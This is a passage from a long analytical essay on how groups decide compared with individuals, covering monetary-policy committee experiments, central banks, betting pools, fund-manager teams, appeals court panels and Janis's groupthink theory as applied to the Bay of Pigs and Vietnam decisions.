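The London gap looks much larger partly because the London game deducted four times as many points for the same miss. On the Princeton scale, the gap would be about 7 points.

At Princeton the difference in spread was more striking than the difference in averages. The standard deviation of scores was 10.1 for individuals and 4.7 for groups. Groups also made fewer bad mistakes. They first moved the interest rate in the wrong direction 9.5% of the time, compared with 15.7% for individuals. If the five members' errors had been independent, a majority would have been wrong only 3% of the time. But the members were watching the same figures, so they probably shared many of their errors.

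Blinder and Morgan found that groups decided no more slowly than individuals, contrary to Blinder's impression that committees are slow. They measured speed by how much new data people waited for before deciding. It made no difference whether a group needed a majority or unanimity. Once three or four students agreed, the others almost always agreed at once.

In London, the computer set the interest rate at the median of the five members' votes. Lombardelli and colleagues found that this helped by neutralising the worst players, some of whom scored far below zero when they played alone. But committees also did better than their median members did alone, so members seem to have learned from one another. A rule that used full knowledge of the economy scored 85, so committees closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between individuals and that benchmark. Only 9% of committees moved interest rates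 more than the rule would have, compared with 92% of individuals.

Discussion made no significant difference to the scores. Committees that could discuss their votes scored 67, and those that could only see one another's votes scored 69. In Cooper and Kagel's experiments, by contrast, one-way advice was a poor substitute for conversation. The London students may have managed without discussion because they saw five votes and a result every quarter, and could work out which of their colleagues to imitate.

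The Berkeley experiment varied the size of the group and whether it had a leader. Groups of eight scored only 1.3 points more than groups of four after Blinder and Morgan adjusted for the members' ability, apparently because the larger groups changed the interest rate a little less often. The member who had scored highest alone became the leader, who announced the group's decisions, broke ties and earned double. Leaders had outscored the others by 10.8 points on average, yet groups with leaders did no better than groups without them.

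This is weak evidence about dominant chairmen, because the student leaders' only formal power was to break ties, which were rare. Blinder and Morgan cite an estimate that Arthur Burns, who led the Federal Reserve in the 1970s, had about as much influence on its interest-rate decisions as all his colleagues combined. By contrast, Mervyn King sometimes let his colleagues outvote him when he was governor of the Bank of England.

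The students also had the same goal, because the scoring formula set the exact penalty for an extra point of unemployment. Real committee members may disagree about how bad unemployment is, and they wait much longer to find out whether they were right.

### Real central banks

Real committees are hard to compare with single governors because few single governors are left. Lombardelli and colleagues cite a 1999 survey in which 79 of 88 central banks used some kind of committee. Economists have therefore mostly compared committees of different sizes. Helge Berger and Volker Nitsch studied more than 30 countries from 1960 to 2000 and found that inflation was lowest where about seven to ten people set monetary policy.

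This does not show that adding members to a small committee would lower inflation. A government that cares about stable prices may appoint a well-designed committee, but it may also give the committee more independence, hire better economists and borrow less. Any of these could explain the lower inflation.

Comparing one country before and after a change of system removes some of these differences, but governments rarely change one thing at a time. Until May 1997, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Britain's finance minister, set interest rates. The new government gave that decision to a committee at the Bank of England. This replaced one person with several, but it also replaced a politician, who might want low rates before an election, with officials and economists who did not stand for election. Better results after 1997 could come from either change.

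New Zealand's central bank was already independent when a committee took over its interest rate decisions, but its record still can't show what a single governor would have done. The law made the governor solely responsible for interest rates until April 2019, when a committee of seven took over. In practice the change was smaller, because the governor had been making decisions with a few senior colleagues since 2013. The same reform required the bank to support employment as well as stable prices, and the pandemic arrived within a year. New Zealand's inflation reached 7.3% in 2022, but it also reached 7.8% in Australia and 9.1% in the United States, where committees had set rates all along.

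Critics also complain that central bank committees agree too readily. In 2023, a House of Lords committee criticised the Bank of England for a lack of diversity in its thinking. Votes alone are weak evidence of this, because members who disagree in the meeting may still vote with the chairman. Using the Federal Reserve's published transcripts, Ellen Meade found that between 1989 and 1997 members disagreed with the proposed interest rate about 30% of the time in discussion, but voted against it only 7.5% of the time.

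A small reluctance to dissent can make a large committee look far more united than it is. If each of eleven colleagues had an independent 30% chance of voting against the chairman, the vote would be unanimous only 2% of the time. If that chance were 7.5%, the vote would be unanimous 42% of the time.

Votes became much less uniform in 2025. In August the Bank of England's nine members split three ways and had to hold a second vote for the first time, in which they voted 5 to 4 to cut the interest rate. They split 5 to 4 again in December and in February 2026. New Zealand's committee divided 4 to 2 in August 2025. At the Federal Reserve, three of the twelve voters opposed the December 2025 rate cut, two because they wanted no cut and one because he wanted a bigger one.

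Such open disagreement weakens the claim that these committees always suppress dissent, but it does not prove that their members were thinking more independently. President Trump was publicly demanding lower interest rates at the time, and Stephen Miran, the member who wanted the bigger cut, was on leave from his job as the president's chief economic adviser. The economic outlook was also unusually unclear, which would divide even a committee whose members had always spoken freely.

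### Betting on the ice

Every year people bet on the minute when the ice will break up on the Tanana River at Nenana, in Alaska. Tickets cost $2 in 2002, and the jackpot was $304,000. Adams and Ferreira used about 290,000 of that year's bets to compare people betting alone with groups, which they identified by names such as "7 Lucky Ladies".

Individuals and groups both guessed 4 May on average, the same as the historical average. The standard deviation was 6.84 days for individuals' guesses and 5.94 for groups'. If two people's preferred dates had a correlation of 0.5, splitting the difference between them would reduce the standard deviation by about this much. Individuals were also nearly twice as likely as groups to pick a date earlier than any break-up on record.

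The groups' bets followed the pattern of past break-ups more closely than individual bets did. Kugler and colleagues describe the group bets as closer to the actual break-ups, but that is true only in this limited sense. In 2002 the ice broke on 7 May, a date that about 6% of the bets in each category had picked. A moderate bet isn't necessarily a better one, because winners share the jackpot and a popular date is likely to pay less.

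People with odd hunches might prefer to bet alone. To check this, Adams and Ferreira looked at 351 people whose names appeared on both solo and group bets. Among them, the difference in standard deviation shrank to about 0.4 days. The remaining difference rules out the explanation that only moderate people join groups. It does not show that the groups compromised, because someone with both a sensible guess and a wild one may bet the first with friends and the second alone.

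The result held in 2008, when some groups had registered their members and the researchers could be sure they were groups. The difference was 1.4 days, larger than when the researchers had to rely on names to identify groups.

### Teams of fund managers

Professional investors have more at stake than people buying a $2 betting ticket. In *Is a Team Different from the Sum of its Parts?*, Bär, Kempf and Ruenzi studied American share funds from 1994 to 2003, using 12,339 yearly observations. They measured how strongly each fund bet on the whole market, small companies, cheap shares and shares that had recently risen, and how far these bets differed from the average for similar funds.

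Teams' bets were 9% to 15% less extreme than single managers' bets, depending on the type of bet. Teams' results were also less extreme. Single managers ran about 66% of the funds in the middle of the range of returns, but 75% of the best 1% and 74% of the worst 1%. An investor who cared only about avoiding the worst returns should therefore have preferred a team, although teams were also less likely to achieve the best ones.

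Bär and colleagues go too far in concluding that the data reject the theory that groups shift towards extremes. They did not know what each manager would have chosen alone, so they could not measure a choice shift. Some teams may have polarized while compromise in other teams more than offset this.

The database Bär and colleagues used also often misreported whether a fund had one manager or several. Patel and Sarkissian (2017), in *To Group or Not to Group?*, checked 100 funds against official filings and found that it was right only 77% of the time. If the errors were random, they would have shrunk the measured difference between teams and individuals to roughly half its true size, so they probably don't explain why teams looked more moderate.

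It may explain why earlier researchers found no benefit to returns. With a more accurate database covering 1992 to 2010, Patel and Sarkissian found that teams earned about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year more than single managers, without taking more risk. Teams of three had the clearest advantage. Patel and Sarkissian also found that teams concentrated more on particular industries than single managers did, whereas Bär and colleagues had found that they concentrated less.

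Companies also choose which funds get teams, and the share of funds with teams rose from 12% in 1994 to 52% in 2003. A company might well give a lower-risk fund to a team and a riskier one to a star manager. Both studies controlled for the size and age of the fund, among other things, but they could not control for everything a company knows about its managers.

### Judges who draw their colleagues by lot

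American appeals courts avoid much of this problem because they usually assign cases to panels of three judges at random. In *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004) used the party of the appointing president as a rough guide to each judge's politics, then asked whether judges voted differently depending on who else was on the panel.

Judges voted more along party lines when they sat with colleagues from the same party, on subjects such as employment discrimination, campaign finance and environmental regulation. Across the subjects in the study, Republican appointees cast liberal votes roughly 40% of the time and Democratic appointees about 50%. When all three judges came from the same party, the figures were about 33% for Republicans and 60% for Democrats. Judges who sat with two colleagues from the other party voted much more like those colleagues.

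Judges are assigned to panels by chance, so this is the best evidence outside the laboratory that a group's membership changes how its members act. It is weaker evidence that members change one another's minds, because appeals judges seldom dissent. A dissent takes work and usually changes nothing. Suppose that Republican appointees privately favour the liberal side 35% of the time and Democratic appointees 60%, that each judge decides independently, and that an outvoted judge always goes along with the majority.

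| Panel | Chance that all three votes are liberal |
|---|---|
| Three Republican appointees | 28% |
| Two Republican, one Democratic | 40% |
| One Republican, two Democratic | 53% |
| Three Democratic appointees | 65% |

A Republican appointee's recorded votes would then be 28% liberal on one panel and 53% liberal on another, even though no judge had persuaded another. The real pattern is close to this. Persuasion may still play a part, because a colleague from the other party can point out facts or precedents the majority would have missed. The majority may also write a more cautious ruling if it fears that a dissent will attract the Supreme Court's attention.

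The same example shows how panels can be more moderate overall than single judges even though some panels are more extreme. With equal numbers of judges from each party, a quarter of the panels would have three judges from the same party. The chance of a liberal ruling would range from 28% to 65% depending on the panel, compared with 35% to 60% before a single judge. But most panels would be mixed, so its standard deviation would be 10.8 percentage points, slightly less than the 12.5 points with single judges.

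### Feedback, values or membership?

The judges fit the suggested pattern only in part. Sunstein and colleagues found that judges' votes on abortion and the death penalty followed party lines but did not depend on who else was on the panel. If contested values caused polarization, it should have been strongest on these subjects. Perhaps these judges had made up their minds long before and had nothing to learn from one another, and they may also have cared enough to dissent. In criminal appeals, neither a judge's own party nor the colleagues' parties mattered much. The law leaves judges less freedom than politicians have, and Sunstein, Schkade and colleagues (2006) found in *Studying Judges with Numbers* that it constrains judges even in hard cases.

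Groups probably don't need feedback to become more moderate either. The people betting on the ice learn one date a year, which tells them very little about whether their method was good, but groups still made less extreme bets. Compromise alone would produce that result. Feedback matters more for helping a group improve at its task, as the students did when they watched unemployment and inflation respond to their votes.

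The case for mixed membership is stronger, because courts assign judges to panels at random and the results match laboratory experiments in which opposing subgroups moved towards each other. But a ruler who appoints only people who agree with him has a council that always resembles a panel of judges from a single party.

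## Groupthink and the Bay of Pigs

A council can approve a bad plan even when several of its members privately doubt it. On 17 April 1961, about 1,400 Cuban exiles, armed and trained by the CIA, landed at the Bay of Pigs on Cuba's south coast to overthrow Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy had approved the landing after weeks of meetings with some of the most capable people in American government, and he later asked, "How could we have been so stupid?"

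Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, blamed the failure on the way the group worked together. His theory of groupthink, published in 1971, is still the most famous explanation of why ruling groups fail. Later research supports parts of it, but not the part Janis considered most important.

### Janis's theory

In *Groupthink*, Janis blamed such failures on close-knit groups striving for agreement. He later developed the idea into a causal chain, which *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out in full. The first three rows of the table list the conditions for groupthink, and the other rows list the later steps in order.

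| Stage | What it includes |
|---|---|
| A close-knit group | Moderate or high cohesion, which is necessary for groupthink but not sufficient |
| Faults in the organisation | Insulation from outsiders; no tradition of impartial leadership; no rules requiring methodical procedure; members with similar backgrounds and beliefs |
| A provocative situation | A stressful outside threat, with little hope of a better solution than the leader's; low self-esteem after recent failures, or because the task seems too hard or no option seems moral |
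| Striving for agreement | The wish to agree overrides critical appraisal |
| Eight symptoms | Illusion of invulnerability; belief in the group's own morality; shared rationalisations; stereotypes of outsiders; self-censorship; illusion of unanimity; pressure on dissenters; self-appointed "mindguards" |
| Seven defects in the decision | Incomplete survey of alternatives; incomplete survey of objectives; failure to re-examine the preferred choice; failure to re-examine rejected choices; poor search for information; bias in using it; no contingency plans |
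| Result | A low probability of success |

A mindguard protects the leader and other members from unwelcome information, much as a bodyguard protects them from attack. Self-censorship creates an illusion of unanimity because people take silence for agreement. If four of nine ministers oppose a plan and say nothing, each may believe that the other eight support it.

Janis thought people who share responsibility for a frightening decision support one another's self-esteem. Believing that the plan can't fail makes them less anxious, and believing in their own goodness spares them guilt. He distinguished this from conforming for fear of punishment. People who feel accepted by a group are less afraid to speak, he argued, but they may have absorbed its norms so thoroughly that they no longer want to criticise. His theory therefore predicts that friendlier groups are more prone to groupthink. He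 did not think all close-knit groups decide badly, and he expected a group with good procedures to decide better than any of its members could alone.

### Comparing fiascos with successes

Janis developed the theory by reading historical accounts of four American failures and two successes. The failures were the lack of preparation for the attack on Pearl Harbor, the decision to cross into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs and the escalation of the war in Vietnam. The successes were the Marshall Plan, which helped rebuild Europe after the Second World War, and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. In 1982 he added the Watergate cover-up as another failure.

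The Bay of Pigs and the Cuban missile crisis make the best comparison, because Kennedy consulted mostly the same people both times. Their intelligence and personalities can't easily explain why they did badly in April 1961 and well eighteen months later. Janis thought the group did better because Kennedy had changed how it worked. But Kennedy had also gained experience and learned to distrust confident experts, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of procedure.

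### How Kennedy approved the landing

Kennedy inherited the plan from President Eisenhower. According to a chronology reproduced by the A-Mark Foundation, in early February he twice asked his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, whether the departments had settled their differences over Cuba, and said he wanted to hear about any that remained. Bundy told him that the Defense Department and the CIA were enthusiastic and the State Department was much less so.

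On 11 March Richard Bissell, who ran the operation for the CIA, presented four options, all using the exile force. The CIA preferred a landing near Trinidad, a town close to the Escambray mountains. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X* describes what followed. Kennedy was willing to go ahead but thought this plan would make the American role too obvious. Four days later the CIA proposed the Bay of Pigs, a thinly populated swamp about 100 miles to the west. It had an airstrip, so the United States could pretend that the exiles' bombers were flying from inside Cuba. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed forces, called the new plan "feasible" but thought Trinidad had better prospects. They also warned that few Cubans might be able to reach such a remote place to help.

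The Joint Chiefs had given the Trinidad plan a "fair chance" of ultimate success if it attracted local support. The officer responsible for the phrase later said he had meant odds of about three to one against. Kennedy approved the Bay of Pigs plan on 16 March but kept the right to cancel it until 24 hours before the landing. A planning paper of the same date, in the National Archives, estimated that a quarter of Cubans would actively support a force that established itself on the island.

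The fullest discussion took place on 4 April. Time's *How the Cuban Invasion Failed* lists those present, including Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, Joint Chiefs chairman General Lyman Lemnitzer and CIA director Allen Dulles. Bundy, several specialists on Latin America and the historian Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, also attended. The one outsider, Senator William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, spoke against the invasion. Janis reports that Kennedy then moved on without asking anyone to respond. When Kennedy asked the members for their votes, he did not call on Schlesinger, although he knew Schlesinger had serious doubts.

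Even the official records differ on how united the meeting was. According to the summary, all the advisers except Fulbright supported the plan. But the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961-1963, Volume X, Cuba, 1961-1962* prints notes that a general wrote five weeks later, in which Rusk also opposed it. In the same notes, Kennedy again asked about landing the exiles in groups of 200 to 250. Colonel Jack Hawkins, who was helping to prepare them, replied that Castro would eliminate such small groups one by one.

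The doubts had little effect over the next two weeks. Schlesinger sent Kennedy a memorandum on 5 April arguing that the world would blame the United States no matter how Cuban the force looked. He wrote that a single landing would probably not topple Castro and that a long struggle would create pressure to send in the Marines. When Kennedy asked Rusk for his opinion on 6 April, Rusk said the plan was as good as anyone could devise.

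Rusk had also received a memorandum from his deputy, Bowles. In *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Bowles)*, Bowles (1961) called the proposal "profoundly disturbing". Rusk did not pass on this objection, or those of two other officials, to the group. In the press report *Kennedy View on Cuba Aired*, Schlesinger said that President Kennedy never saw Bowles's memorandum. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, took Schlesinger aside at a party and told him that the president had made up his mind and that everyone should now help him.

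By 10 April Schlesinger was writing about how to present the invasion to the public. He advised that subordinate officials should tell any necessary lies, and saw merit in Rusk's suggestion that someone else make the final decision in Kennedy's absence, so that they could take the blame if the invasion went badly. On 13 April Hawkins reported from Guatemala that he was confident the exiles could overthrow Castro, and his report removed most of Kennedy's remaining doubts.

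The exiles' bombers attacked Cuban airfields on 15 April but destroyed only part of Castro's air force. The next day Kennedy, on Rusk's advice, postponed a second strike to make the American role less visible. Rusk offered to let Bissell and Dulles's deputy argue their case directly to the president, but they declined. Castro's remaining planes sank two of the exiles' ships and much of their ammunition, and the last resistance on the beach collapsed on 19 April.

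### What Janis saw in these meetings

Janis found the symptoms of groupthink throughout this episode. Kennedy's advisers believed they could hide the American role even after newspapers reported on the preparations, and Janis took this as a sign of an illusion of invulnerability. They thought a few obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force, that his army was weak and that he could not put down an uprising. Some of these beliefs came from bad intelligence, but Janis thought it more important that nobody had challenged the CIA's assumptions. He called Robert Kennedy and Rusk mindguards.

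He also criticised the president's leadership. Kennedy probably asked more sceptical questions than anyone else, but he let the CIA's representatives answer each doubt at once, without asking whether others shared it, so the people who most wanted the operation dominated every meeting. Schlesinger later wrote that he bitterly regretted his silence, and that the circumstances of the discussion had overcome his urge to protest.

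Schlesinger's own memorandum makes his case less clear-cut. He begins it by apologising for the poorly ordered answer he gave when Kennedy asked his opinion after the meeting of 4 April. So Kennedy did consult him, though not where the others could hear. Schlesinger was also less firmly opposed to the invasion than Janis suggests. He told Kennedy that the risks of invading only "slightly outweigh" the risks of abandoning the plan.

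Schlesinger's silence in the meetings does not fit Janis's definition of groupthink either. Janis meant a loss of critical thinking that people do not notice in themselves, whereas Schlesinger knew what he thought and kept quiet. Clark McCauley, who reanalysed Janis's cases in 1989, concluded that members of the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam groups had complied in public without being convinced. A ruler who wants better advice can use a private conversation or a secret ballot to uncover the doubts of people who are only complying, but neither will reveal doubts that people have already talked themselves out of.

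The group was also not obviously close-knit. The administration was less than three months old, and Schlesinger said Kennedy had to rely on military and intelligence officials he barely knew.

### What the planners kept to themselves

The CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, spent almost six months investigating the failure. The National Security Archive (2026) summarises his report, which remained secret until the 1990s. Kirkpatrick found that Bissell had counted on the landing to set off an uprising, although the CIA had no evidence that many Cubans could or would join. He judged that CIA officials should have told the president to stop the operation, but had instead let the White House believe that success was still likely. Bissell's office wrote a rebuttal, and Hawkins put much of the blame on the political limits Kennedy had imposed, including the cancellation of air strikes.

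Private notes that Dulles wrote in the mid-1960s support Kirkpatrick on the main point. Vandenbroucke's *The "Confessions" of Allen Dulles* compares the notes with an article that Dulles drafted to defend himself but never published. Dulles admitted that Kennedy wanted two incompatible things, a quiet landing that the United States could deny and a popular uprising that needed as much publicity as possible. He and his colleagues did not point this out, because an argument might have hardened Kennedy against the kind of action they wanted. They also expected that Kennedy would authorise whatever the invasion needed once it was in trouble. Dulles had seen other covert operations begin with strict limits that later disappeared.

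These notes are fairly convincing because they reflect badly on Dulles, who wrote them. If he was right about his own motives, livelier debate among Kennedy's other advisers might not have been enough. Some members of this group were deliberately withholding what they knew, whereas groups in the hidden-profile experiments overlooked facts without meaning to.

The records leave some doubt about how much Kennedy was told. He liked the idea that defeated exiles could escape to the mountains and become guerrillas. This made sense under the old plan to land at Trinidad, but about 80 miles of largely impassable swamp separated the Bay of Pigs from the Escambray mountains, as anyone in the room could have seen on a map. According to the State Department, Bissell told Kennedy on 29 March that if the landing failed, the whole force would have to withdraw. Yet the official investigation, led by General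 Maxwell Taylor, found that the belief in a guerrilla escape had greatly influenced Kennedy and his senior officials. Bissell himself later said that the CIA never made the implications clear. Perhaps he told Kennedy about the withdrawal but didn't explain why the exiles could no longer escape to the mountains.

In 1998 the organisational psychologist Roderick Kramer reconsidered the decision using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that had appeared since Janis wrote. He argued that Janis had exaggerated the group's wish to stay united and underestimated the role of politics. Kramer thought Kennedy judged his options mainly by how they would affect his political position and reputation. Cancelling would mean disbanding a force that Eisenhower had urged him to support, and opponents could accuse him of wasting the last good chance to remove Castro. He could expect condemnation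 abroad if he invaded openly.

A small, deniable landing seemed to avoid both dangers. But each change that made the operation less visible also made it less likely to work. Dulles complained in his notes that there had been "enough doubting Thomases to dull the attack" but too few to cancel it. People who disagree about interest rates can usually compromise on a sensible rate, but here the compromise between invading and not invading was an invasion without enough air power to protect its ships.

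Kramer's explanation accounts for Kennedy's choices better than Janis's does, but it accounts less well for the behaviour of his advisers, since a president worried about his reputation had good reason to want someone to tell him the plan would fail. Poor management made such a warning less likely. A month after the invasion, Bundy told Kennedy in a memorandum quoted by American Heritage that the president was hard to keep still and that calling three meetings in five days was foolish.

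*Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) proposes another explanation, that the advisers drove one another to extremes as they tried to outdo one another in acting against an enemy. This is hard to reconcile with the president's repeated cuts to the operation, but it fits the days after the defeat much better. Bowles described a cabinet meeting on 20 April as "almost savage", and two days later he watched Robert Kennedy attack anyone who suggested going slowly. By early May the administration had agreed that its policy should still aim at Castro's downfall.

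### What the missile crisis recordings revealed

In October 1962, American reconnaissance planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Kennedy assembled a group of advisers known as ExCom. Over several days they considered air strikes, an invasion, a blockade and diplomacy, sometimes splitting into smaller groups. Kennedy stayed away from some meetings so the advisers would speak more freely. He chose a blockade, and the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles.

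Janis treated the Cuban missile crisis deliberations as a model of good procedure, but he had to rely on participants' accounts. Kennedy had secretly recorded many of the meetings, and historians published extensive transcripts in the 1990s. The recordings support Janis on one important point. On the first day Kennedy thought an air strike on the missiles was almost certain, but by the fifth he had chosen the blockade. The group had re-examined its leader's first preference, which the Bay of Pigs group never did.

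The recordings fit Janis's account less well at the end of the crisis. On 27 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly offered to trade the missiles in Cuba for American missiles in Turkey. Most of ExCom opposed this, but Kennedy kept arguing that the rest of the world would think the trade fair. That evening he met a smaller group, which agreed that Robert Kennedy would privately assure the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be removed, and hid the assurance from the rest of ExCom. Kennedy was thus more cautious than most of his advisers, and he partly bypassed them to reach the compromise that helped end the crisis.

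Some scholars find groupthink in ExCom as well. McCauley thought the group agreed too quickly that it needed a military response, but then chose carefully among the possible kinds. Qureshi (2026), in *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that ExCom wrongly saw the missiles as part of a plan against West Berlin, and that the White House punished Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, for favouring a peaceful settlement. A shared mistake is weak evidence of groupthink, since poor information can lead everyone to the same mistake. The treatment of Stevenson is better evidence of pressure on dissenters, but the press attack that called him an appeaser appeared weeks after the crisis, so it could not have silenced him during the meetings.

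### Tests of the theory

*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed 11 laboratory studies and a larger number of case analyses. In one of the experiments, Matie Flowers had teams of students decide what a school should do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order. Some teams were made up of friends and others of strangers. She trained some leaders to press for their own solution and others to encourage discussion. Teams with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. Whether the members were friends made no difference.

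Carrie Leana also found that directive leaders narrowed the discussion. Their groups tended to accept the leader's solution, although members privately agreed with it less than members of other groups did. She found more self-censorship in groups that were not cohesive, the opposite of what Janis predicted. A meta-analysis of nine laboratory studies found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions, but suggested that cohesion might harm decisions in large groups whose members are drawn together by liking one another rather than by commitment to the task.

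Philip Tetlock and colleagues carried out the most thorough test on historical cases in 1992. They used a standard set of statements to describe each group's behaviour in ten decisions, as portrayed in historical books and articles. They then compared each description with ideal patterns of groupthink and of careful decision-making. The results matched Janis's classification of his five failures and two successes. The researchers also modelled the causal chain statistically. They found strong links from faults in organisation and procedure to striving for agreement, then to the symptoms of groupthink, and then to defective decisions, but only weak links from cohesion and from a stressful situation.

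The table compares the evidence from cases and experiments in Esser's review.

| Proposed cause of groupthink | Historical cases | Laboratory experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | Weak link in Tetlock and colleagues' model; present in all eight decisions McCauley studied, including the two good ones | Mostly no effect, or mixed results |
| Directive leadership | One of McCauley's three best predictors | Four studies in favour, one mixed |
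| Insulation from outsiders | One of McCauley's three best predictors | One study, with mixed results |
| Members who are alike | One of McCauley's three best predictors | Little direct evidence |
| Poor procedure | Strong link when combined with other organisational faults | Three studies in favour, one finding no effect |
| Stress | Weak link | Some evidence that threats to the group worsen decisions |

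The evidence on directive leadership is the strongest, because experimenters assigned some leaders their styles and different methods gave similar results. The evidence on procedure is weaker. One of the three favourable studies found an effect only after the researchers regrouped the teams by how cohesive the members said they felt. Another compared voting rules and found that groups requiring unanimity made worse decisions than those using majority rule.

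Defenders of Janis reply that the experiments hardly tested cohesion. Some researchers just told strangers that they were likely to get along, which is very different from sharing power and danger for years. This objection to the laboratory studies is reasonable, but it does not explain why cohesion also failed to distinguish good decisions from bad ones in real governments. If nearly all inner circles are cohesive, cohesion might be necessary for groupthink, as Janis said, but it would be of little use for predicting which groups will fail.

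### The trouble with starting from fiascos

Janis chose cases whose outcomes he already knew. Suppose 60% of government groups have a self-assured chairman and this has no effect on their success. A researcher who looks only at failures will find such a chairman in most of them and may blame him. Janis avoided the simplest form of this mistake by including successes, but he developed his theory from the same few cases he used to illustrate it. A harmless feature found in 60% of groups has only a 2% chance of appearing in all four original failures and in neither success. But if he had considered 40 such features, there would be a 57% chance that at least one of them fitted this pattern.

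Knowing the outcome can also affect how people describe the way a decision was made. After a failure, participants remember the doubts they did not voice and historians look for ignored warnings, while after a success the same silence may look like confidence. Tetlock and colleagues could not fully avoid this problem, because they relied on accounts by writers who knew how each decision had turned out.

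Their results nevertheless help to counter the charge that groupthink is just a name for failure. They classified the attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980 as a careful decision, although the mission was a disaster. Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth ran a broader test in 1987 on 19 international crises that American presidents faced between 1947 and 1973. They scored each decision for seven defects and scored its outcome separately. Decisions with more defects tended to have worse results for American interests and to increase international conflict. In their 2010 book *Groupthink versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow studied 39 foreign-policy cases from nine administrations and also found that better decision processes were associated with better outcomes.

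These larger samples make it less likely that a few unusual cases misled Janis. They support his claim that bad procedure leads to bad outcomes more than his claim that a wish for agreement causes the bad procedure. Even the relationship between procedure and outcome may not be entirely causal, because a desperate situation can produce both hurried meetings and a bad result.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the syndrome a group must show. Aldag and Fuller argued that support for the theory requires evidence of all its conditions, symptoms and defects. In 1989, Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer had taken the looser view that researchers can recognise groupthink from the overall pattern even if some symptoms are missing. They studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and found twice as many statements pointing towards groupthink as against it. The looser view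 makes sense for a symptom such as stereotyping an enemy, since NASA had no enemy to stereotype. But without a comparable successful launch to study, Esser and Lindoerfer could not tell whether the same signs were common before launches that went well.

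## Escalation in Vietnam and Johnson's Tuesday lunch group

The escalation in Vietnam, Janis's other main example of groupthink under a president, took years instead of weeks. When Lyndon Johnson succeeded Kennedy in November 1963, about 16,000 American military advisers were helping South Vietnam fight the Viet Cong, Communist guerrillas backed by North Vietnam. By the end of 1968 more than half a million American troops were there. Janis blamed the small circle of advisers who discussed the war with Johnson over lunch, usually on Tuesdays.

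### The Tuesday lunch

According to Smith (1988), who had been executive secretary of the National Security Council, Johnson held the first lunch in August 1964. His only guests were Rusk, McNamara and Bundy, who had all advised Kennedy on the Bay of Pigs. At first a month could pass between lunches, but later the group met almost every week, and the director of the CIA, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the press secretary often came too. Johnson preferred it to the full council partly because nothing leaked to the newspapers. The council mostly discussed future problems, while the lunches dealt with decisions he had to make at once.

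Many of those decisions were about what to bomb. *Memorandum for the Record* (Califano, 1965) describes a midday meeting in September 1965 at which Rusk was worried about attacking two bridges between Hanoi and the Chinese border. Johnson approved Rusk's suggestion to limit the attacks on each bridge to one day. The group was still discussing individual railway bridges in the last months of the administration.

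For years nobody took minutes at the Tuesday lunches. In May 1967 Benjamin Read, who ran the State Department's secretariat, described how the lunches worked to a journalist, whose notes appear in the National Security Archive's *The Tuesday Lunch* (1967). Read helped to draw up the agenda, which usually had about a dozen items, but afterwards he heard only the results and did not know what position Rusk, his own chief, had taken. An aide, Tom Johnson, later took notes for the president's use, but the record still has gaps. Historians at the State Department found no formal record of the lunch on 7 January 1969, and their *Editorial Note* relies on what the secretary of defense told his staff the next morning.

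Such secrecy made it hard to coordinate bombing with diplomacy. William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and the State Department's senior official for East Asia, said in the same interviews that he and Rusk were boarding a plane when they heard about air strikes on Hanoi in early December 1966. The strikes interfered with a secret attempt to arrange peace talks through Warsaw. But he also said the government deliberately bombed the Hanoi area again on 13 December despite the Warsaw contacts, so poor communication was only part of the problem.

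Read thought the lunches gave Johnson too few opposing arguments. McGeorge Bundy and Bill Moyers, another White House aide, had passed on the doubts of junior officials, but Walt Rostow, who replaced Bundy in 1966, was more of an advocate. The members were "tired men" who knew one another well, and bringing in other people took effort. Read's account is good evidence for Janis because he gave it before anyone knew how the war would end, but he was describing the group in 1967, two years after Johnson had committed the country to a major war.

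### The start of sustained bombing

Officials prepared to bomb North Vietnam long before Johnson ordered it. The New York Times, citing the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the war, reported that officials had drawn up a list of targets by May 1964. They had also drafted a resolution for Congress, which passed a version of it in August after reported attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin.

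George Ball, the under secretary of state, was the most persistent opponent of escalation. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* describes a long memorandum he sent to Rusk, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy on 5 October. The memorandum set out four options: continue as before, take over the war, bomb the North or seek a political settlement. Johnson apparently did not read it until Moyers gave it to him early the next year.

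By then the plans had expanded into a two-phase programme, which Logevall (2004) describes in *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam*. The first phase included retaliatory air strikes if the Viet Cong carried out a major attack, and the second included sustained bombing of the North and almost certainly American ground troops. On 27 January 1965 Bundy wrote to Johnson that he and McNamara favoured using more military power. He also recommended that officials study the alternative and argue out both courses in front of the president (quoted in The 60s at 50, *Wednesday, January 27, 1965*, 2015).

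The Viet Cong attacked an American base at Pleiku on 7 February, while Bundy was in South Vietnam. He returned with a long memorandum in favour of a bombing campaign. Bundy (1969) recalled in *Oral History Transcript* that Johnson read it in his bedroom that night and asked, "Well, isn't that all decided?" This surprised Bundy, who had thought the question was still open.

Ball objected to the bombing, and some officials in the State Department's intelligence bureau and some of Bundy's younger staff had doubts. Vice President Humphrey made a different argument in a memorandum that Lawrence discusses in *The Prisoner of Events in Vietnam*. Humphrey thought withdrawal would do Johnson the least political harm at home in 1965, because he had just won a huge election victory. Johnson shut Humphrey out of the discussions because of this advice. The sustained bombing began on 2 March.

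### The July troop decision

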